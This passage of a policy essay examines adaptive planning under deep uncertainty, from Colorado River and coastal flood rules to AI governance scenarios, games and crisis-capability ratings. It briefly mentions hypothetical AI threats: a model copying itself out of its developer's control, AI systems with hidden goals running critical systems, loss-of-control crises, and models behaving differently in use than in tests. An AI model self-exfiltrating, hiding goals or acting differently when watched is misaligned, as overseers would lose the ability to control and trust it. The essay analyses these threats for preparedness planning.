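A developer can also change its triggers or the responses attached to them. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the February 2026 version dropped this commitment. The new version also turned some demanding safeguards, including a high standard of security against model theft, into recommendations for the industry. GovAI adds that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards it already had.

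Anthropic's reason is that if one careful company paused, less careful ones could set the pace. This is a serious argument, and it applies to any trigger whose response hurts a company that acts alone and helps only if others join in. The timing still gives critics grounds for suspicion. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the old policy's threshold for AI research. Other organisations can plan little around a commitment that a company removes as the trigger approaches, even if the company has good reasons.

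Adaptive planning involves some revision, because planners learn which signposts work. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late and concluding that rushed tests were worse. It also admitted that it could not reliably predict how much further its models could grow before crossing a threshold, although its old policy relied on such a safety margin. At the pace METR now reports, a time horizon more than triples in six months, so a planner using that interval would need to set the trigger less than a third of the way to the tipping point, even before allowing time to respond.

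After dropping the commitment, Anthropic still paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause doesn't cover development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing down. The current policy allows such steps but doesn't commit the company to them, so a competitor or government could not have counted on this pause in advance.

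### A public registry of responses

Mengesha's main criticism is that each company's triggers apply only to that company's actions. The frameworks also treat each hazard separately. Suppose a model copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself, or a cyberattack disables safety systems in biological laboratories. The developer, cloud providers, laboratories and government agencies would all have to act, and some would first discuss their responses during the crisis.

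Uncertainty about other people's responses can also weaken prevention. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could avoid a shared catastrophe by contributing enough money. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. AI companies face a similar problem when they disagree about where the danger lies and can't see what their rivals would do about it.

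The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would choose scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file if-then plans for them. Each plan would state what triggers action, what the organisation would do, and what resources it has set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and conflicts, and suggest changes. The scenarios could be public while the detailed plans stayed restricted.

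Organisations with better plans might get access to public computing power or government contracts. They could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were reached. But this would give a company a reason to file a trigger so high or so vague that nobody could show it had been reached. The authority would have to judge the triggers as well as enforce them, and it would face the same measurement problems as METR and Anthropic.

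Mengesha accepts that organisations may file plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and that the plans may create false confidence. A basic registry would need only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. The exercises may be the most useful part, because they would show how long each response takes, and setting a trigger requires knowing that.

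## What these methods have achieved in water and coastal planning

Water and flood agencies have used these methods for about twenty years, so they have the longest record to examine. There is plenty of evidence that agencies use the methods, less about whether the methods influence decisions, and little about whether they improve outcomes. An agency's analysts may use a method and the agency may still make the decision it would have made anyway. Even if the analysis influences the decision, the outcome may be no better than under ordinary planning.

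### Early work in California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, east of Los Angeles, was one of the first water agencies to work with RAND on climate change. In the mid-2000s it served about 800,000 people and expected up to 300,000 more by 2025. Groundwater provided 56 per cent of its supply and imports 32 per cent. Few Californian agencies had formally included climate change in their plans at the time.

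RAND's analysts simulated the agency's 2005 long-term plan in hundreds of futures. It failed mainly in those where the climate became much drier, climate change cut water imports by more than expected, and less rain soaked into the groundwater. The analysts then tested additions such as greater efficiency and more recycled water, introduced either immediately or only if supplies ran low. With these additions, the plan failed in fewer futures.

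RAND's researchers thought the analysis had been very helpful to the agency. But the 2005 plan already relied on a large expansion of recycling and groundwater storage, so it is hard to tell whether the analysis changed the agency's decisions or gave it another argument for what it wanted to do.

In *Addressing Climate Change in Local Water Agency Plans*, Groves, Bloom and colleagues (2013) studied water supply in California's Sierra foothills. They found that the eastern part of their study area could face shortages in conditions only slightly drier than those on record, even after the planned new supplies arrived. Using water more efficiently in towns and adding reservoir storage reduced this risk.

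Other agencies have used the methods in different ways. *Climate Change and Water Utility Planning* reports that the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California used RDM to choose triggers, and that California's Department of Water Resources added it to an existing scenario-planning process. Denver Water moved to scenario planning. An agency that stops relying on a single forecast therefore has several options, and RDM has to be compared with the others as well as with forecasting.

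### A warning on the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven American states and Mexico. A 1922 compact allocates 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year to the four Upper Basin states and the same amount to the three Lower Basin states: Arizona, California and Nevada (Casanova, 2026, *Arizona joins Nevada to fight federal Colorado River plan*). An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons, enough for three Arizona homes for a year. Together the shares total 15 million acre-feet, but from 2016 to 2025 the river's natural flow averaged only 12.1 million a year. Water stored in two huge reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, has helped cover the gap.

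In 2012 the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the main dams, finished a study of the river's next 50 years with the seven states. RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (2012) describes how its researchers joined the team to help analyse the gap between supply and demand. The team combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two assumptions about how the reservoirs would operate:

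1,959 × 6 × 2 = 23,508 futures

The team used scenario discovery to find a simple description of the futures in which the Lower Basin ran into trouble. In those futures, the river's long-term average flow was below 15 million acre-feet a year, and flow averaged below 13 million during an eight-year drought. The team then tested how much different packages of measures, including conservation, reuse and desalination, reduced the failures.

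The next ten years were drier than the drought in that description. From 2012 to 2021 the flow averaged 11.8 million acre-feet a year, the lowest ten-year average recorded up to then. The team had identified a real danger, but its study did not commit anyone to act. The main operating rules, which dated from 2007, stayed in force until 2026. Extra measures in 2014, 2019 and 2024 reduced water use, but storage in the two reservoirs kept falling.

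### New rules for the river

The Bureau of Reclamation kept using the methods after 2012. Its analysis of the rules that would replace those of 2007 is among the most important uses of DMDU by any government. According to its *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the bureau chose these methods because the probabilistic projections in earlier plans had not conveyed the real risks, which contributed to poor protection against the drought. The bureau had also invested in better forecasts since 2004, with only limited success.

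The Bureau of Reclamation tested each set of rules in 400 futures. According to its January draft, its analysts designed the sample to include flows outside the historical record and to leave few gaps between the kinds of conditions tested. They also built an online tool that let states, tribes and members of the public design their own rules.

The standards were that the water should always stay above 3,500 feet in Lake Powell and 975 feet in Lake Mead. If Lake Powell falls below 3,490 feet, Glen Canyon Dam cannot generate electricity and may be unable to release enough water downstream. The analysts counted the futures in which each set of rules met these standards, which is a form of robust satisficing. They then looked for the average flow from 2027 to 2036 that best predicted a failure, which amounts to scenario discovery with a single condition.

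| Rules | Largest yearly cut in deliveries (million acre-feet) | Futures in which Lake Powell passes | Futures in which Lake Mead passes | Average flow at or below which Lake Powell is likely to fail (million acre-feet a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 4% | 32% | 19.6 |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 62% | 11.9 |
| Supply Driven, cuts by seniority of water rights | 2.1 | 35% | 69% | 12.5 |
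| Supply Driven, cuts in proportion | 2.1 | 35% | 81% | 12.5 |
| Preferred Alternative | 3.6 | 58% | 72% | 10.1 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 74% | 9.3 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 77% | 8.1 |

The cuts include assumed reductions in deliveries to Mexico. The size of the largest cut is a poor guide to how well the rules protect Lake Powell. The Preferred Alternative allows deeper cuts than Enhanced Coordination but protects the lake in fewer futures, partly because it releases more water from Glen Canyon Dam.

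The ranking depends on the measure, as it did in McPhail and colleagues' comparison. Lake Powell passes in more futures under the Supply Driven rules than under Basic Coordination, but the Supply Driven rules become likely to fail at a higher average flow, that is, in a milder drought. The two measures cover slightly different periods, and an average flow doesn't show the order of wet and dry years.

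The percentages are not probabilities, so the bureau compared the dangerous flows with the historical record to judge whether they were plausible. The Preferred Alternative is likely to fail at Lake Powell if the flow averages 10.1 million acre-feet or less, about 15 per cent below the driest ten years on record. The bureau concluded that such a failure was reasonably unlikely by 2036. But it also estimated that the ten years ending in 2026 would set a new record low of about 11.5 million acre-feet, and the failure threshold is only about 12 per cent below that.

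The federal government didn't choose the most robust rules for Lake Powell. The lake passes in 94 per cent of futures under Maximum Operational Flexibility, against 58 per cent under the Preferred Alternative, but Maximum Operational Flexibility makes larger average cuts to farms and cities. Protecting one lake can also harm the other. In the driest group of futures, Lake Mead is below 975 feet in 49 per cent of months under the Preferred Alternative and in 56 per cent under Maximum Operational Flexibility. The bureau argued that its choice balanced these losses, a value judgement that it couldn't make by counting futures.

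On 21 August 2026 the Secretary of the Interior, Doug Burgum, signed the decision and the first set of rules, for 2027 and 2028. Lake Powell and Lake Mead had just reached record lows, according to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). The decision sets broad limits until 2036, within which the department expects to issue new rules about every two years. Officials must consult on further action if forecasts show Lake Powell falling below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000 feet, but these triggers do not specify what the action would be.

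The methods clearly shaped how the government compared its options, but it is less clear how much they changed its choice. The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) reports that the winter of 2025–26 brought the lowest snowpack on record and that the two reservoirs together held only 12.5 million acre-feet. Officials facing those figures would probably have wanted deeper cuts whatever method they used. Politics also contributed to the adaptive design. The department had intended the rules to last about 20 years but moved to a ten-year framework after the states failed to agree.

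### A conflict the analysis did not settle

Supporters of RDM hope that people who disagree about the future can still agree on a plan. The seven Colorado River states reached no agreement despite more than four years of consultation, a common set of simulations, and several meetings of their governors convened by the Secretary.

Nevada sued within days of the decision. KSL's *The first lawsuit has been filed over feds' new plan* reports mandatory cuts of 1.25 million acre-feet a year for two years, a sixth of the Lower Basin's normal share. Nevada's allocation of 300,000 acre-feet, the smallest of the three states', could fall by more than 70 per cent, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Nevada sues federal government over cuts to ‘already meager’ Colorado River water* (2026). In October, Arizona asked to join the case, arguing that the plan puts the whole burden on three states.

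Arizona's lawsuit was moving slowly at the end of the year. Klepp (2026), in *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*, reported on 6 November that the government had requested a delay. Heath (2026), in *Lawsuit challenges new Colorado River rules over dangers to threatened Grand Canyon*, reported on 3 December that another suit accuses the agencies of breaking endangered species and environmental review laws.

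The states disagree mainly about who should give up water, so they could accept all 400 futures and still not settle the dispute. Under the federal limits, cuts in the Lower Basin can reach 3 million acre-feet a year, while the Upper Basin's contributions are voluntary and capped at 200,000. The Upper Basin states reply that they have never used their full share and already go short of water when there is little snow.

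The bureau's five headline measures cover the levels of the two lakes, emergency reductions when Lake Mead is almost empty, the average cut, and releases from Glen Canyon Dam. None measures each state's share of the cuts. A set of rules can therefore be robust for the river system and bad for Nevada in every future. Analysts can add a measure of each state's losses, but the parties would still have to agree on what division is fair.

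### Louisiana cancels its largest project

Louisiana's coast has lost about 2,000 square miles of land since the 1930s, and the state's Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority prepares a master plan to slow the loss. For the 2012 plan, RAND built a planning tool that compared projects by cost, land gained and flood damage avoided. Louisiana considered nearly 400 projects and chose 109, at a cost of $50 billion over 50 years.

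The state's detailed models of land, water and vegetation took a long time to run, so planners tested the projects in two main scenarios, one moderate and one less optimistic. The scenarios differed in how much the sea rose, how much the land sank, and other physical conditions. Planners could check whether a project was still worth building if the sea rose faster, but they could find far fewer harmful combinations of conditions than with the thousands of scenarios used on the Colorado.

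The best-known project was the Mid-Barataria sediment diversion. It would have opened a channel from the Mississippi to carry up to 75,000 cubic feet of muddy water a second into a shrinking wetland, where the mud would build new land. The state expected the wetland to have about 21 square miles more land by 2070 than it would without the project. Settlement money from the Deepwater Horizon oil spill was to pay for it, and work began in August 2023.

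Fishing communities had opposed the diversion for years because the fresh water would damage oyster and shrimp grounds. Plaquemines Parish, where the channel was to be built, went to court. Jeff Landry, who became governor in January 2024, objected to the harm to fisheries and the cost, which had grown to about $3 billion. In April 2025 the US Army Corps of Engineers suspended the permit, and in July the state cancelled the project after spending more than $500 million. The state planned to consider a smaller diversion instead.

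The project failed because a new state government weighed fisheries and cost differently, a change that the scenarios left out. The cancellation doesn't prove that the diversion was a bad idea or that the coastal models were wrong. Planners could have treated political support as another uncertainty and asked which projects would survive losing it. A single channel that produces nothing until it is finished is more exposed to an election than a programme of many small marsh projects, each of which adds some land. The planners may have had good physical reasons to prefer the channel, but they should also have tested its political risk.

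### The Thames and the Netherlands

The clearest examples of adaptive plans come from Europe. The Thames Barrier has protected London from storm surges since the early 1980s, and its engineers designed it to do so until 2030. In the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, England's Environment Agency concluded that the barrier could last until about 2070 with improvements to the rest of the system. The agency's central estimate was a sea level rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100, but the agency also tested an extreme rise of 2.7 metres and identified sequences of measures that could cope with it.

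The plan therefore let London postpone a very expensive new barrier. But the existing barrier's engineers had also allowed for a faster rise in sea level than occurred, and any careful review could have found that spare capacity. The new method's more distinctive contribution was a set of ten indicators to monitor, including sea level, the condition of the defences and how often the barrier closes, and a full review every ten years.

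In 2023, the first full review of the Thames Estuary 2100 plan led the Environment Agency to bring forward the deadline for raising riverside defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. The agency also set 2040 as the date by which the government should decide how to replace or extend the barrier. It changed the timetable while there was still time to build, as an adaptive plan is meant to allow. Getting local councils and landowners to pay for the higher walls will be harder than changing the timetable.

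The Dutch Delta Programme has a stronger legal footing. A law in force since 2012 gives it a commissioner and a dedicated fund and requires a yearly report to parliament. The programme reviews its main decisions every six years. Its planners use four scenarios, which combine faster or slower climate change with stronger or weaker economic growth. The Colorado study used 23,508 futures, but a set of four is small enough for many regional authorities to share.

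In 2008 a Dutch government commission recommended letting the IJsselmeer, the country's largest lake, rise by up to 1.5 metres so that its water could still drain into a rising sea, which would have required higher dikes around the whole lake. In 2014 the Delta Programme decided instead to hold the winter level steady until at least 2050 and install pumps, leaving a limited rise as a later option. The government can add pumps in stages as the sea rises, so it avoided committing early to one distant forecast.

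However, the programme also relies on ordinary expected-cost analysis, which DMDU's supporters often criticise, so any success it has will be due partly to that analysis. The 2008 commission wanted flood protection to be ten times as strong everywhere. Carel Eijgenraam and other Dutch economists multiplied the probability of floods by the damage they would do, compared the result with the cost of higher dikes, and recommended large improvements only in some areas. They estimated that this would save €7.8 billion in investment. The Dutch had long records of water levels and detailed models of their dikes, so probabilities were useful for setting today's standards even though nobody could give reliable ones for the sea level in 2100.

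### How people respond to the analysis

Official documents show which method an agency used, but rarely what officials would have decided without it. Researchers have tried to learn more by studying the people who use the results. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) describes a series of workshops with the Inland Empire agency. The researchers wanted to keep a record of the process and refine their approach for later projects.

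Workshops like these can show whether managers understand the analysis and find it useful. They are weak evidence of its influence on decisions, because an agency that agrees to take part is already interested, and managers may be polite to researchers who have spent years on their problem. Managers' comments at the end of a workshop may also differ from what their board approves a year later.

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of the method from these other influences. Min Gong, Robert Lempert and colleagues published one in 2017 in which participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery. All of them used a computer tool to explore similar options, but some saw the uncertainty as a set of scenarios and others as a probabilistic forecast. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but those who saw scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often.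 This seemed to be largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

The experiment is good evidence that the way analysts present uncertainty can change a choice. It also suggests that scenarios may do this by drawing attention to disasters, however unlikely, and so making people more cautious. Whether that caution improves the choice depends on how likely the disasters are. The participants also didn't have to defend their choices to voters, fishermen or a court.

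### Why better outcomes are hard to prove

To show that a method produces better outcomes, researchers would need to compare agencies that used it with similar agencies that did not, or an agency's plan with the one it would otherwise have chosen. The Colorado simulations compare sets of rules, not planning methods, and someone using ordinary expected value could have chosen the same rules by giving enough weight to dry futures. The cases in California, Louisiana, London and the Netherlands also lack a comparison plan made with ordinary methods.

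The long horizons make this worse. The Thames plan runs to 2100, and Londoners may not learn for decades whether the timing of a new barrier was right. Until then, the absence of a flood is weak evidence for the plan, since the existing barrier would have stopped most surges under any sensible plan. A robust plan also includes protection that may never be needed. If the sea rises slowly, a cheaper plan will look better in hindsight, even if the extra protection was reasonable given what people knew.

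The people who report the results often have a stake in them. RAND's researchers wrote the main accounts of the Inland Empire and Sierra foothills projects, and RAND described its part in the 2012 Colorado study as an innovative approach. The Bureau of Reclamation had less to do with developing the method, but it has to defend its analysis in court. The accounts may still be accurate, and the bureau did make the uncomfortable admission that earlier projections had hidden the risks. But the method's developers have little reason to publish projects whose results the agency ignored, so the published cases probably look better than the average one.

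Researchers could make more use of past data to test RDM. They could give two teams the records available in 2007, ask one to write reservoir rules using RDM and the other to write them using ordinary forecasts, and then simulate both sets of rules with the river flows that followed. Both teams would know something about the drought, and one river's history is only one test. Repeating the exercise for many rivers would still be more informative than another description of a successful workshop.

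The Colorado will provide a limited test by 2036. If the river averages more than 12.5 million acre-feet a year, the bureau's thresholds suggest that Lake Powell would stay above 3,500 feet under every alternative except No Action. If it averages 8.1 million or less, all the alternatives would probably fail. The result will distinguish between the rules only if the flow is between those figures, as it was in the ten years ending in 2026, when it averaged about 11.5 million. If the next ten years are similar, the lake should stay above 3,500 feet under the Preferred Alternative but would probably fall below that level under Basic Coordination or the Supply Driven rules. That would be good evidence for deeper cuts, but a planner who had simply forecast another dry decade could have recommended them too.

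## Attempts to use these methods in AI governance

No AI policy seems to have gone through an analysis like the one behind the Colorado River rules, in which officials compared options across hundreds of simulated futures. Governments and researchers have used parts of the approach. They have written scenarios, run games, rated government capabilities against a list of crises, and proposed or built simulations. Only the ratings and one simulation produced figures for comparing options, and that simulation models firms in a consumer market. Other writers have adopted the vocabulary of deep uncertainty, or the maximin rule, without calculating anything. RDM began at RAND, but RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) takes its examples of RDM's use from water, energy and coastal resilience.

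The hardest part of RDM to apply to AI governance is the R in XLRM, the relationships that link an action to its results. There is no trusted model of how a law or a grant changes the course of AI, so each attempt has to use a substitute, usually somebody's judgement.

### Five scenarios for the British government

The simplest attempts provide only scenarios of the future. The best documented of these is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June as a shared starting point for British government departments.

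The office built its original set in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. It chose five factors that were both important and highly uncertain: AI's capability, who owns it and who can use it, its safety, how widely people use it, and geopolitics. For each factor, the team described two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. They checked every outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. That left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

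Voting for a diverse set of futures covers more of the range than choosing the most likely ones. But the experts cut the list before anyone had tested a policy on it. Scenario discovery tests policies before narrowing the list, so a combination that seems uninteresting in general can stay on it if it causes a particular plan to fail.

The 2026 update kept the number of scenarios at five.

| Scenario | AI's abilities in 2030 | Other features | Closest 2023 scenario |
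|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Little disruption, most harms contained | AI Disappoints |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Capable open models, widespread misuse | AI Wild West |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Economic boom, people still oversee most work | None |
| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Heavy job losses, profits go mainly overseas | AI Disrupts the Workforce |
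| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Arms race, AI systems with hidden goals run critical systems | AI on a Knife Edge |

The office rewrote the evidence and separated job losses from the spread of AI, giving six uncertain factors. It added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities, and merged an older scenario about unpredictable AI into Take-Off. It also revised some scores on its five-point scale, lowering capability in Open Frontier from 3 to 1 and safety in Take-Off from 4 to 1. Six factors with two extremes each would give 64 combinations, but the office describes no new round of elimination or voting. The current list of scenarios therefore depends on the 2023 vote and the team's later judgement.

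The two slowest scenarios are already out of date on software. In both, AI systems in 2030 can do software tasks that would take an experienced person days, but METR's time horizon for public models had passed three working days by November 2026. Slow Burn now describes something closer to a standstill in software progress than a slowdown. Its assumption that people will remain better than AI at open-ended work may still be right.

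The office deliberately gives no likelihoods and assumes no action by the British government, so that departments can test any policy against the same background. It also says that the real future will mix elements of several scenarios or move from one to another. That is sensible advice for a workshop, but it means a department can't put the five scenarios directly into a payoff table, where exactly one scenario has to occur.

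The office also doesn't offer a rule for choosing between policies. Under its guidance on stress testing, officials work out how a policy would perform in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and what to start, stop or adapt. It comes closest to a rule in suggesting that they might prioritize actions common to more than one scenario. Without a standard for success, this leaves most of the choice open. Even with a standard, policies can tie, as Build and Split do for the AI funder at 50 points.

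### A health department tries the scenarios

According to the Government Office for Science, departments across government have used its scenarios to test policies. In its detailed example, the Department of Health and Social Care treated highly capable AI as a certainty and kept only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. Officials extended these further into the future and considered what each would mean for patients, staff, fairness, and the health and care systems. They then refined the scenarios using interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector.

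The published account does not name any policy that passed, failed or changed as a result. It describes a department adapting scenarios, a step that comes before testing a policy against them.

Dropping two scenarios could matter more than anything in the interviews. When the AI funder drops its Long scenario, the minimax regret choice changes from Split to Sprint. A health department that drops the slow futures may likewise overlook the cost of buying systems that disappoint. It also leaves out Open Frontier, the scenario in which open models narrow the gap with the best systems and misuse spreads. In that scenario, a hospital could suffer a serious cyberattack even if AI never matches a doctor.

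The department would do better to state in advance what evidence justifies dropping a scenario than to defend its choice by pointing to how fast AI has improved. Sarma and colleagues, for example, suggest revising the assumptions behind long timelines if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they automate more than half of AI research.

### What games can show

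In a policy game, players take the roles of officials or companies and respond to a crisis as it unfolds, and their decisions replace the missing model. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma et al., 2026) reports on 26 such games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. The games used two scenarios set after the arrival of AGI, one about an economic crisis and one about business and civil society.

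In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs much faster than existing safety nets could handle. The overall conclusion was that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

This is useful evidence about what experienced people think they would lack in a crisis. It is weaker evidence about whether the crisis will happen, because the games began by assuming severe disruption. Nor do 26 games amount to 26 futures. Repeating two scenarios with new players shows how much the players' responses vary, while the assumptions about AI stay much the same. Even if RAND had drawn a new future at random for every game, there would have been about a one in four chance of missing a problem that occurs in 5 per cent of futures:

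0.95^26 ≈ 0.26

A game's rules can also determine what players learn from it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game about competition to build very powerful AI. Its designers wrote the rules so that companies race ahead unless governments intervene early. Players who see this happen learn what the designers believe. That belief may be correct, but it needs evidence from outside the game.

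The players' behaviour is more informative. In some games they took strong action on AI safety early, then turned to other goals in later rounds. They also usually showed little awareness that early choices would limit later ones. The designers did not have to write these mistakes into the rules, and a programmer building a simulation might never think to include them.

Simulation is better than games for comparing strategies. An analyst can run Build and Sprint in the same future, then change one assumption and run both again. Players who repeat a game remember what happened, and new players bring different habits, so a difference between two games may have nothing to do with the policy. A research team could use games to discover how governments lose interest, then vary how quickly they do in a simulation.

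### Rating capabilities against a list of crises

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) came closer to RDM by using explicit rules to compare options. It started from a weakness in official planning. Britain's security risk assessment ranks threats by likelihood and impact, and excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials consider extremely unlikely. An influenza pandemic topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations for it did not allow for a disease, such as COVID-19, that people without symptoms could spread.

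The team collected 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each combination. They also listed 65 capabilities a government might need, each made up of an action and a target, such as containing an AI model or its computing power.

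For each capability in each scenario, raters judged whether the capability was relevant, whether a competent government could use it without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. The team then calculated the share of scenarios in which each capability passed five different tests.

| Rule | What a capability must do to pass in a scenario |
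|---|---|
| No-regret | Help noticeably without the worst side effects |
| Decisive-only | Change the course of the crisis without the worst side effects |
| Do-no-harm | Help noticeably at no more than operating cost |
| Load-bearing | Help noticeably and have no substitute |
| Worst-case | Help noticeably and have no substitute, in a scenario that threatens human existence |

All five are forms of robust satisficing. The no-regret rule doesn't calculate regret, because it doesn't compare a capability with the best alternative. The team also uses "minimax" for a strategy of holding whatever has no substitute, but the rule for that strategy counts scenarios instead of comparing worst outcomes.

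Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if a larger study confirms this result, a government could start preparing before it has agreed on its attitude to risk. But the rules agree partly because four of them set the same minimum score for effectiveness. The result changed under the decisive-only rule, which sets a higher minimum. Mobilising institutions passed in only 4 per cent of the 28 scenarios (about one), while containing the deployment of an AI system passed in 32 per cent (about nine).

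The data are also thin. The team did the ratings themselves and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They treat the rankings as tentative and present the study as a demonstration. They also acknowledge that when every scenario counts equally, the choice of scenarios implicitly weights the results. For example, 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an earlier US national list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism, which tilted the list towards that threat.

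Scoring capabilities one at a time can mislead, because in some loss-of-control scenarios the response needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once. The team warn that a government with only some of them may in effect have none. A government that bought the three highest-ranked capabilities could therefore still fail completely in those scenarios. To check this, analysts would need to compare whole packages of capabilities and their costs, which the ratings leave out.

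The study advises governments to decide now which institution would lead in each kind of AI crisis, and to check their working relationships with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators. This advice is more reliable than the study's rankings, because both steps are cheap and the raters judged that all but one of the 13 capabilities would need preparation before a crisis. Mengesha, who also proposed the public registry of responses, does not settle when to invest in the more expensive capabilities.

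### Proposals for full simulation

Max Reddel introduced DMDU to policy researchers interested in effective altruism in a 2022 talk, later written up as *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*. In 2023 Reddel proposed the most ambitious plan, which was to apply the whole method to AI governance. Analysts would build an agent-based model, a simulation in which developers, regulators and members of the public each follow their own rules and respond to one another. The analysts would then search for promising combinations of policies, as in multi-scenario RDM, and test them in tens of thousands of futures.

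Reddel sketched two uses, one on fairness between demographic groups and one on existential risk, and called both rough. The proposal did not include a working model. In 2026, advocates were still asking for one, in the form of shared software that policy institutes could adapt to their own plans. This would save money, but any mistakes in the model would affect every institute that relied on it.

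The difficulty is deciding how the simulated actors behave. If a government requires a licence to train large models, a company might comply, move abroad, or split its training into smaller runs. Reddel advised against borrowing rules from economic models that assume stable markets and perfect foresight, but any replacement rules would also need evidence. RDM partly addresses this problem, because analysts can treat the companies' response as one of the uncertainties and vary it. They would learn which responses defeat the policy, but only among those they had thought to include.

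*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance and recommends treating policies as hypotheses to test before use. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) outlines a policy laboratory that would simulate companies and regulators to find which rules strengthen or undermine one another, and when a rule increases the harm it is meant to reduce.

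*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates firms that learn how to stay just inside a regulator's rules, and samples many combinations of assumptions with a Latin hypercube, as RAND's analysts do. The main result is that firms bunch more at a rule's limit when they can calculate more precisely where it lies. A one-standard-deviation increase in this precision raised bunching by 0.97 standard deviations in the signals the regulator sees and by 0.78 in the firms' conduct. Imitation between firms had a much smaller effect on conduct, at about 0.1.

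The study also compares types of regulator. Consumers suffered less harm under a regulator that learned by trial and error than under fixed, calculable rules, but this regulator changed its rules more often than any other type. The author suspects that it had too little training and notes that its goals did not fully include stability. When the study minimised consumer harm, rule changes and two measures of gaming together, it found ten results that no other result beat on all four measures. As in many-objective RDM, somebody still has to choose among these trade-offs.

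If the result about exact limits holds for AI companies, a developer that knows the precise test score at which a capability threshold triggers new safeguards could aim just below it. But the simulated firms sell to consumers in an invented market, and a developer competing to build the most capable model may have little incentive to stop below a threshold. Someone would have to add this competitive motive to the simulation before using it to design AI policy.

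### Reducing vulnerability instead of predicting

Some advice on deep uncertainty can be used without a model. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) introduced a short guide for governments on 4 December, prepared with the support of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. They point out that officials usually assess a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its severity, and that for AI both can be guesswork. For example, officials may know that AI can help with some cyberattacks without knowing how many more attacks to expect. AI systems also sometimes behave differently in use than in tests.

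The guide therefore recommends that governments make society harder to damage by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread, and keeping the ability to change course as they learn more. This approach is appealing because many protections work against several threats. A hospital that can operate without its computers for a week is better prepared for a cyberattack, whether the attacker is a criminal, a hostile state or an AI system acting on its own.

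But a government cannot reduce every vulnerability at once. To choose between hospital backups and better screening of synthetic DNA orders, officials need some idea of how likely each threat is, or a list of scenarios to count. The guide doesn't rule out using probabilities, but it argues against relying on them alone. General protection also means missing some opportunities, which is why Split ranks above Reserve under minimax regret in the AI funder's original table.

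### The legal case for maximin

Some legal scholars apply a decision rule directly to AI. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) disputes the view that dangers nobody can quantify do not justify government restrictions on AI. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetically modified crops without exact figures. Tokson argues that when a new technology carries more than a trivial risk of catastrophe, governments can use maximin and choose the policy with the best worst case. Tokson considers AI a prime example, and supported a Californian bill that would have set basic safety requirements for the most advanced models.

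*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" would justify regulating AI even without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. It also cites a European court judgment under which precaution gives public health and safety priority over economic interests.

Sunstein is more hesitant about maximin itself. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule reasonable when the chooser cannot estimate probabilities, cares little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and would find the worst results of the other options unacceptable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these three conditions and added that the threat must be realistic.

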